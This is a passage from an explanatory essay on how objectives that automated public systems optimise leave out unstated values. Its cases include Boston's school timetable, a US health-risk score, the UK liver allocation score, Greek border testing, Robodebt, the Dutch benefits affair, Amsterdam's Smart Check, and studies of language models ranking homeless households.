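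The program searched for a timetable that gave teenagers later starts, kept young children from finishing late in the afternoon, and used as few buses as possible. The timetable it found did very well on these measures, and would have raised the share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%.

The objective left out the routines that families had built around the old hours. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 84% of schools would have had new times. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes the family of a three-year-old at a school in the Dorchester district, where the start would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15. Schools that started earlier would also have finished earlier, but the program counted only the buses the city would no longer pay for and not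 the afternoon childcare that parents would have to buy.

Officials had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 public meetings. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) explains that this did little to prepare officials for the reaction because they had not shown families how their own schedules would change or let them experiment with the model. People had approved of later starts for teenagers in general, then learned in December 2017 that their six-year-old would start at 7:15 the next autumn.

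Hundreds of parents came to a school committee meeting. One parent told the members, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," according to a press report collected by the parents' group QUEST. The superintendent withdrew the timetable on 22 December, about two weeks after the committee had approved it, so the predicted harm did not occur.

It is still unclear whether the plan would have been fairer than the hours it was meant to replace. One objection QUEST collected was that it would significantly harm families of colour. But Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts argued that white children had more than their share of the convenient hours and that the new timetable would have spread them evenly. Both could be right, because an equal share of 7:15 starts does more harm to a parent on fixed hourly shifts than to one who can work from home.

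The district kept the routing part of the software, which had already cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. By 2019 other school districts were planning to use it, as MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reported. In August 2023 Louisville, Kentucky, introduced new routes and start times from AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of the MIT work. On the first day some children got home close to ten at night, and the district closed its schools for more than a week. The plan ran too few buses to absorb delays. Spare capacity is another value that an objective based on cost tends to omit.

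Boston's designers could easily have limited disruption, for example by specifying that no school's start time could move by more than 30 minutes. But a high school that opened at 7:20 could then have moved only to 7:50, and teenagers would have gained little sleep. Omitting a limit was a fault in the specification, and correcting it would have exposed a political choice about whether to let teenagers sleep later by burdening young children's families or by spending more of taxpayers' money. The old timetable had also imposed early mornings on some children, but no one had had to vote for it as a whole.

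### The American health-risk score

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give very sick patients extra nurses and appointments. They choose the patients using a score bought from a firm, which calculates it from insurance records. The programmes' stated aim is to help those who need care most, but the best-known of these scores was built to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

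In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan compared this score with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

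The score did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The gap arose because hospitals and doctors had spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes much of this difference to barriers to getting care. A patient who couldn't get time off work to see a specialist cost less, so the program ranked her as less in need of help.

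The unstated value was that equally sick people should have an equal chance of extra care. To measure the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes this rise to replacing the proxy, but that was a separate test with a smaller effect.)

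In that other test, the researchers trained three new programs on the same records and changed only the *label*, the outcome that each learned to predict:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%.

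Researchers now call this fault *label bias*, which *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines as training a model on a biased proxy instead of the ideal target. Ordinary accuracy checks compare predictions with the proxy, so they can't reveal this bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because they also had diagnoses, blood tests and the patients' race.

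New York's regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the score, and asked it either to show that the score did not discriminate or to stop using it. A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination through such tools, but its requirement to look for risky tools covers only those that use traits such as race as an input, which this score did not. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the detailed findings come from one algorithm at one hospital, so it is also uncertain how far the problem extends.

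Of the four failures, this is the clearest case of a poor specification. A better label was available in the same records, and using it reduced the harm sharply. The new label isn't perfect, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded illness either. The choice of cost may not have been an innocent mistake. Insurers buy such programmes to save money, so predicted cost may have matched their aim quite well and conflicted only with the public one. But even an insurer that cared only about savings should have preferred to predict avoidable cost, since extra nurses can't reduce the price of an operation the patient needs anyway.

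### The British liver transplant score

Before 2018, regional transplant centres in the UK largely decided who received each donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims for the national scheme that replaced this system: more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the designers considered giving priority to the sickest patients (need), those likely to live longest after a transplant (utility), or those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). They chose benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations in which this rule reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life.

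For each liver, a formula uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to predict how long that patient would survive with and without the transplant. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver. But the formula counts survival only up to five years, because the designers had ready access to only five years of follow-up data.

Two imaginary patients show what this does, if both are certain to live as long as the forecast:

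| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Gain counted over five years | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Gain counted over ten years | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Gain counted over a lifetime | 32.6 | 13.3 |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime, but the five-year score ranks the older patient first. The younger patient moves ahead only when the formula covers more than 15.7 years, so even ten years of data would not have changed the order.

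The horizon also left little difference between benefit and need. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the forecast with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although the main reason for adopting the score was to take account of survival after one.

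Researchers who modelled scores from the records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit found a large effect of age, with a median score of 1,317 days for patients aged 60 and over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures rated the two groups as equally ill. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, that showed younger people waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Younger patients had waited longer even before 2018, but the gap then widened, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*.

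This order has a reasonable defence. The 62-year-old in the table has about eight months to live, while the 30-year-old has more than two years in which another liver may arrive, so offering the first liver to the older patient might save both. But the defence fails if the younger patient's priority doesn't rise quickly enough as she gets sicker. In the Edinburgh data, an older patient could reach a score likely to bring an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed to be in the most urgent category to reach it.

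In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned officials that capping survival at five years would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The warning had no visible effect. The wider public learned of the problem in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. According to Narayanan and colleagues, her liver doctors did not understand the score, no physician could override it, and she had no right of appeal. She worked out the effect of age by entering figures into a calculator that a surgeon had put online.

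Narayanan and colleagues argue that the outcome the formula predicted mattered more for fairness than the 28 inputs, which official descriptions of the scheme listed prominently. A reader who checked the list for unfairness would have found age, and might have assumed that it helped the young.

The formula also contained an error unrelated to the horizon. Other things being equal, it predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it, so patients with cancer rarely received an offer in the first three years. The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups using different sources of data, and each model looked sensible by itself. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the scheme's strange results to argue for more transparency. Officials updated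 the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 they removed the effect of another factor, whether the patient was in hospital.

The scheme's success in meeting its second aim is less certain than its supporters suggest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Some years were clearly better, but the pandemic disrupted others, and part of any gain may come from sharing livers nationally, which would have been possible with a different score.

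A committee reviewed the scheme in 2025. Its draft, as described by the charity for people with the liver disease PSC in PSC Support's *NLOS*, recommended:

- a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
- an appeals process, and a calculator that patients can use
- a system that officials can alter quickly

The last item responds to a serious failure, since some changes that the scheme's own advisers had agreed on had still not been made after more than five years. In December 2025 the medical director, Derek Manas, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would follow. He named two people to lead that work, including Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter of 2023.

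The cancer error came from the data, but the five-year horizon was a fault in the specification. Missing data only partly excused it, because the designers could have estimated later survival roughly from general life tables and had three years' notice of the problem. But correcting the horizon would have raised a political question that the cap had concealed. A score that truly maximised years of life would heavily favour the young, and many people would object to that as well. The reviewers proposed returning to need, the goal that the designers had rejected, rather than restoring the original aim.

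### Greece's border tests

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists, but its laboratories could test only about one arriving household in six for the coronavirus. The public aim was to keep infected visitors from spreading the disease without closing the border. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at every entry point. Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos, Vishal Gupta and colleagues built and evaluated Eva, and described the results in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

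Eva's objective was to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible over the season. At least a day before arrival, travellers filled in a form giving their country, region, age and sex. Eva sorted them into groups and used recent test results to estimate the infection rate in each. It allocated most tests to the groups with the highest estimates and some to groups with few recent results. If 200 travellers from one country had produced two infections, and ten travellers from another had produced none, a system that simply ranked countries by infection rate would never test the second country again. Eva would keep testing it, because ten results can't rule out a serious outbreak.

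In the peak season Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have, partly because those statistics were weak predictors of infection among the people who travelled. The advantage over random testing shrank in October, when fewer tourists came and the laboratories could test a larger share of them.

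These gains are estimates by Eva's designers, who had to model what other policies would have found. Infections found at the border are only a proxy for infections prevented. Greece entered a second national lockdown on 7 November, and the study did not measure how the autumn would have gone without Eva. The study did show that Eva met its stated objective, and Eva does not appear to have compromised any major unstated value.

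One reason is that the items Eva counted were much more alike than those in most policies. One infected tourist poses roughly the same danger as another, whereas a single housing violation could be a loose handrail or a leaking boiler. Almost everyone, including most travellers, also wanted the same result. Eva treated people differently by nationality, age and sex, which might have caused an outcry if it had decided who could enter the country. But it decided only who got a swab, so a traveller chosen for one lost little. Officials and a committee of experts kept the more contentious decisions, such as which countries' citizens needed a negative test before travelling, and lawyers limited the personal data the system could use.

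Eva also received quick and reliable corrections, which none of the other systems had:

| System | Evidence that a decision was right | Time until it arrives | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | A laboratory test | One or two days | A needless swab or a missed infection |
| US health-risk score | The patient's later illnesses | About a year | A very sick patient gets no extra help |
| Boston timetable | Families' experience of the new hours | Months | Lost sleep, work or childcare |
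| Liver score | Survival after the transplant | Five years or more | Possibly a death |
| England's grades | The exam result | Never | A lost university place |

Fast feedback alone would not have been enough. The makers of the health-risk score could compare their predictions with actual costs every year, and those comparisons looked good. Eva's feedback helped because the test measured infection, which is what officials wanted to find. Eva also gathered some of its evidence by testing groups with little existing data, but a hospital can't experiment with livers in this way.

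Like Eva, a welfare agency that looks for fraud searches for rare cases with a limited number of checks. But an investigator's conclusion is much less reliable than a laboratory test, and a family under suspicion may lose its income while it waits.

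## Systems that recover debts and look for welfare fraud

A welfare agency may overpay people who misreport their earnings, or whose circumstances change before anyone updates the file. Governments want that money back, and they also want to catch applicants who lie. Both aims suggest an objective that is easy to count, such as dollars recovered or cases of fraud found. But people also expect a government that demands money to have a legal right to it, and to prove the debt instead of leaving the claimant to disprove it. They expect the repayment to be in proportion to the mistake, and the claimant to have a chance to answer before losing income. Australia and the Netherlands ran national systems that failed to meet these expectations, and Amsterdam later tried to build its own system that would meet them.

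### Robodebt in Australia

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers often report a single total for a much longer period. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing these totals with the earnings claimants had reported, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

According to the later public inquiry into the scheme, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the department used *income averaging* if a person did not respond, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's total. It divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average every fortnight, and treated any excess payment as a debt.

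Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing from January to June, and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Her earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
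| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $375 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $175 |

The apparent debt comes to $2,275 over the 13 fortnights without work. She owes nothing, because she reported her earnings correctly and received the right amount.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, as Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to get a false result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The method therefore made systematic errors about the kind of people who often need benefits. The goal of recovering money gave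 officials no reason to look for these errors, because a false debt raised the total as much as a real one.

The government also had no proper legal basis for raising or recovering debts based on averaging, as it admitted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. People sometimes needed payslips from years earlier to dispute a debt.

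The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and the government later reduced the averaged debts to zero. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In her preface, she was surprised at how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She found it remarkable how little interest officials had taken in whether it was legal. Her report also criticised outside watchdogs, including the ombudsman's office, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

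The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consult welfare advocates before starting such programmes and make arrangements for vulnerable people who would struggle to deal with them. Consultation might have revealed the problem of irregular earnings early, although it would have achieved little if officials had ignored the advice.

Compensation took longer. A first settlement in 2021 provided $112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. It did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered, so lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million, including $475 million for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of $3,800 each. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more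 than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the false debts and the two settlements.

Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to exempt the new payments from tax and income tests. Otherwise, compensation for a false debt could have reduced a person's benefits. The government planned to pay everyone before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

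Some questions about lawful authority remain even though averaging has ended. In October 2026 the government resumed cancelling some people's benefits as a penalty. Welfare groups had warned of unresolved legal problems and weak safeguards, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

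The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare in advance and recovers the money if a parent turns out not to qualify. The tax authority scored applications with a risk model trained on past cases, and officials checked those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

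The tax authority treated the childcare benefit as all or nothing. Under a milder repayment rule, an unfair check might have caused a family only some lost time and worry. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year, and the benefit covers five-sixths, or €10,000, leaving her to pay €2,000. If she can prove only €1,800 of her payments, a proportionate rule would count €11,800 of costs and award her €9,833, so she would repay €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €10,000.

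The tax authority believed the law required this. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. Repayment demands led to poverty and divorce, and some parents lost custody of their children. The whole government resigned over the affair in 2021.

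Ministers had promised compensation in 2020, when they expected several thousand victims. By June 2026, 44,000 people had received €30,000 or more. At least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources of the newspaper NRC whom NL Times cites in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal* (2026). If so, the government paid at least €600 million by mistake.

The dispute concerns parents whom the government counted as victims because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefits without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records show that many had received such letters, but the responsible ministers would not let officials use the records. NRC's sources said that politicians feared another accusation of treating citizens unfairly. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not judge the number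 without reassessing every file. After wrongly presuming that parents were fraudsters, the government may have been too quick to accept them as victims.

Parents with larger losses can claim more, but the process is slow. They can enter their losses on a government website, which may produce an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose SGH, perhaps partly because they want a person to listen to them at last. The foundation completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

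In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and local councils (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The state's liability may still grow, because on 25 November a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to a parliamentary question (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

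The US state of Michigan, using an automated system called MiDAS, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center.

### Could officials have done this without a computer?

One explanation of these scandals is that both governments overlooked existing legal standards, which has little to do with specifying an objective. A clerk with a calculator could have averaged an Australian's income and demanded the same false debt, just as unlawfully. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule because they thought the law required it, and judges agreed with them. Neither government needed a better theory of human values to see its mistake, because Australian law already set out how to calculate a benefit and proportionality is a familiar principle of European administrative law.

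Political attitudes also matter. Holmes contrasted the view that many citizens will need support at some point in their lives with the view that claimants are a cost the government should cut. Officials who take the second view can do harm without any technology. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She had to go to court to get her benefits back.

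Automation let the Australian government pursue welfare debts on a much larger scale. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme* reports that staff made only about 20,000 interventions a year before automation. Robodebt produced unlawful debts for over 100,000 people a year on average. Courts were less able to correct the mistake in time because thousands of letters could go out before the first appeal was heard, and few people would pay a lawyer to fight a $4,000 debt.

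Automation also made it easy to reverse the burden of proof. An official who investigates by hand has to gather payslips or call an employer before claiming a debt, so a case that nobody has time to investigate produces no debt. Under Robodebt, a claimant who never responded could still receive a debt. Gathering the evidence would have taken up the staff time that the scheme was supposed to save. A government could adopt the same default without automation, but it would need clerks to calculate each debt and send each letter.

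The Dutch case fits the legal explanation better. Without the risk model, the tax authority's repayment rule would still have ruined families, though perhaps different ones. Under a proportionate rule, the parent in the example would have owed €167, although the tax authority would still have discriminated by using the model. In Australia, the unlawful method made each debt wrong, and automation let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

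If bad law and hostile politics cause most of the harm, a government that wants to treat claimants fairly should be able to build a decent system. Amsterdam knew about the national scandal and tried to build one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look through each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records or make unannounced home visits. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

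This specification was much better than Robodebt's. Smart Check flagged applications but did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud or owed money. Under the procedure in the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer checked each flagged application, a colleague investigated if necessary, and a third employee made the decision. The city chose a type of model whose scores people could trace to particular inputs. It gave the model 15 inputs, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age.

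The city also took outside advice. Its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway, and its elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the live test.

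Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It estimated whether an application was worth investigating and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The training label was a proxy that depended on the judgement of earlier investigators, which the city admitted was partly subjective.

### Four measures of fairness

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts investigated the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The measures don't all point the same way:

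| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share not worth investigating among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but not on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

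The city decided to equalise the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear the same share of that harm. But equalising one measure can widen the gap in another. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 17.7% to 13.7% and still caught as many applications worth investigating. The share of mistakes among flagged non-Dutch applicants would have fallen from 33.3% to 27.9%, further below the 39.6% for Dutch applicants.

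The figures imply that, in this data, 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. Because those rates differ, no imperfect model could have been equally fair to both groups by every measure.

The first model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

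To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, cases with real problems counted for less and cases without problems counted for more. They did the opposite for Western applicants. The model never saw nationality, but the new weights made it rely less on other facts correlated with nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

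The correction worked only for the groups the city had chosen. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened this gap, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly.

### The live pilot

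In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and was no better than they were at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model may have flagged too many people because it learned from a group in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants, which left its threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues call such a difference between training data and real use a *distribution shift*, and warn that it can make a model look much better in testing than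 it is in practice. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women, a gap of 22%. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the real counts were higher, as they may have been, but a short pilot is still a weak test of fairness between small groups.

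Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year of testing, though he accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In its public register, last changed in September 2025, the city still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

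The failure is evidence that good intentions and careful specification are not enough. Amsterdam named fairness as an aim, chose a measure of it and tested for it, but still got a model that was no better than its caseworkers. The legal explanation doesn't fit this case well, since no court had found the model unlawful and the officials wanted it to be fair. The city did limit the harm by testing the system on a small scale before relying on it and by being willing to stop.

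Stopping still left the process unfair, because caseworkers took over again, with the biases against women and Dutch nationals that the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided a decision about those biases. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thinks politicians should first have debated whether profiling applicants is justified at all, a question that no technical checklist can settle.

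### Looking for fraud or for unclaimed benefits

De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The same question applies to the United States, where eligible people miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, argue that a significant share of government AI is used to find fraud, rule-breaking and other risks, and that improving access gets less attention.

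The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before. The agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes has about 250 AI models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. The tax service uses AI to choose which returns to audit. But Sidhu and Merluzzi don't say how many of the 3,611 uses are aimed at fraud and how many at unclaimed benefits. About half of recent uses support internal work such as finance, staffing and buildings, a category too broad to show that split.

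Looking for fraud is worthwhile because money lost to it can't help anyone else. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced that AI-assisted enforcement had stopped more than $14.6 billion in alleged healthcare fraud. That is about a tenth of the benefits that go unclaimed each year, although the two figures measure different things.

The objectives set for these systems may explain part of the imbalance. Suppose one claimant receives $500 too much and another receives $2,000 less than she is due because she never filled in a form. A system built to maximise money recovered would pursue the first claimant's $500 but would not look for the second claimant, since finding her would recover nothing and would raise the agency's spending. A system built to reduce the total difference between what people receive and what the law entitles them to would look for her first.

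Wisconsin's licensing department used AI for a different goal: shortening the wait for the permits that nurses, builders and others need before they can work. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 35% more licences than in any earlier two-year period, which Sidhu and Merluzzi link to an estimated $54 million in extra wages. The increase in licences may also have had other causes.

Searching for unclaimed benefits would also require personal data, and a model could miss the people who most need help because they appear in few records. But its mistakes would usually do the public less harm than those of a fraud model. If it wrongly identified someone as eligible, they might waste an hour on a form, while a person wrongly flagged by Smart Check could get a visit from an investigator.

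## What language models choose when nobody writes the objective

Amsterdam could examine the threshold Smart Check used to flag welfare applications and measure whom it wrongly flagged. A caseworker could instead paste the same applications into a language model and ask which look suspicious. Nobody would have written a formula or picked a threshold, but the model would still rate some applications as more suspicious than others. Its priorities would come from its training and the wording of the request.

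When nobody specifies an objective, researchers have to infer a language model's priorities from its choices. They have asked models to allocate housing, kidneys and public money, and to judge whether a division of goods is fair. They tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6. Stronger models now exist, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong with current models.

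### Ranking homeless households

US federal policy requires homeless services to consider vulnerability when they allocate scarce housing. More than a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns answers about housing history, health and social support into a score. Critics say it oversimplifies people's needs and is biased against some groups. Caseworkers don't have to follow the score, and they use the kind of discretion Lipsky described.

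Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models could do this ranking, using questionnaire answers from 1,584 households in St. Louis. To keep the data confidential, they used only models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Each model compared two households at a time and chose one for transitional housing, which lasts longer than an emergency shelter and comes with a case manager. The researchers did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, turned the results into a full ranking, and then repeated the process.

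The table gives correlations between rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means a partly reversed order.

| Group | Llama's two runs | DeepSeek's two runs | Llama and the VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and the VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
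| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

In practice, 68 of the single adults received intensive housing. Only about 22 of the top 68 people on Llama's first list would also be in the top 68 on its second, assuming a simple bell-curve relationship between the two lists. Choosing people at random would give an overlap of about 14. The models also seemed to rely on different facts each time. Couch surfing had the most influence on one of Llama's rankings of families, while sleeping in a car had the most influence on the other.

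Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive housing. Between a single adult who received it and one who did not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the recipient higher 69% of the time, Llama 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. Guessing would give 50%. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than guessing, perhaps because so much depends on which homes are free that week.

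The low agreement with the VI-SPDAT is partly due to the researchers' instructions, which said that providers decide according to household need and available resources, but not that St. Louis puts the most vulnerable households first. A new employee with the same instructions might also have ranked people differently from the VI-SPDAT. The omission doesn't excuse the disagreement between two runs of the same model.

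Eight larger models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, did a smaller version of the task, using ten pairs of households from public data. In an earlier study, 458 people recruited online had judged the same pairs. When the people and the models saw only basic facts such as income and disability, both groups sometimes favoured the household more likely to become homeless again and sometimes the one less likely to. Each model usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again, but followed no clear principle across pairs.

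When the models saw only the predicted risks, they became much more consistent. All but GPT-3.5 of the eight models favoured the household at lower risk, the reverse of the city's policy. Many people in the earlier study had made the same choice, so the models' choices were closer to those of laypeople than to those of the official system.

### Firm answers to contested choices

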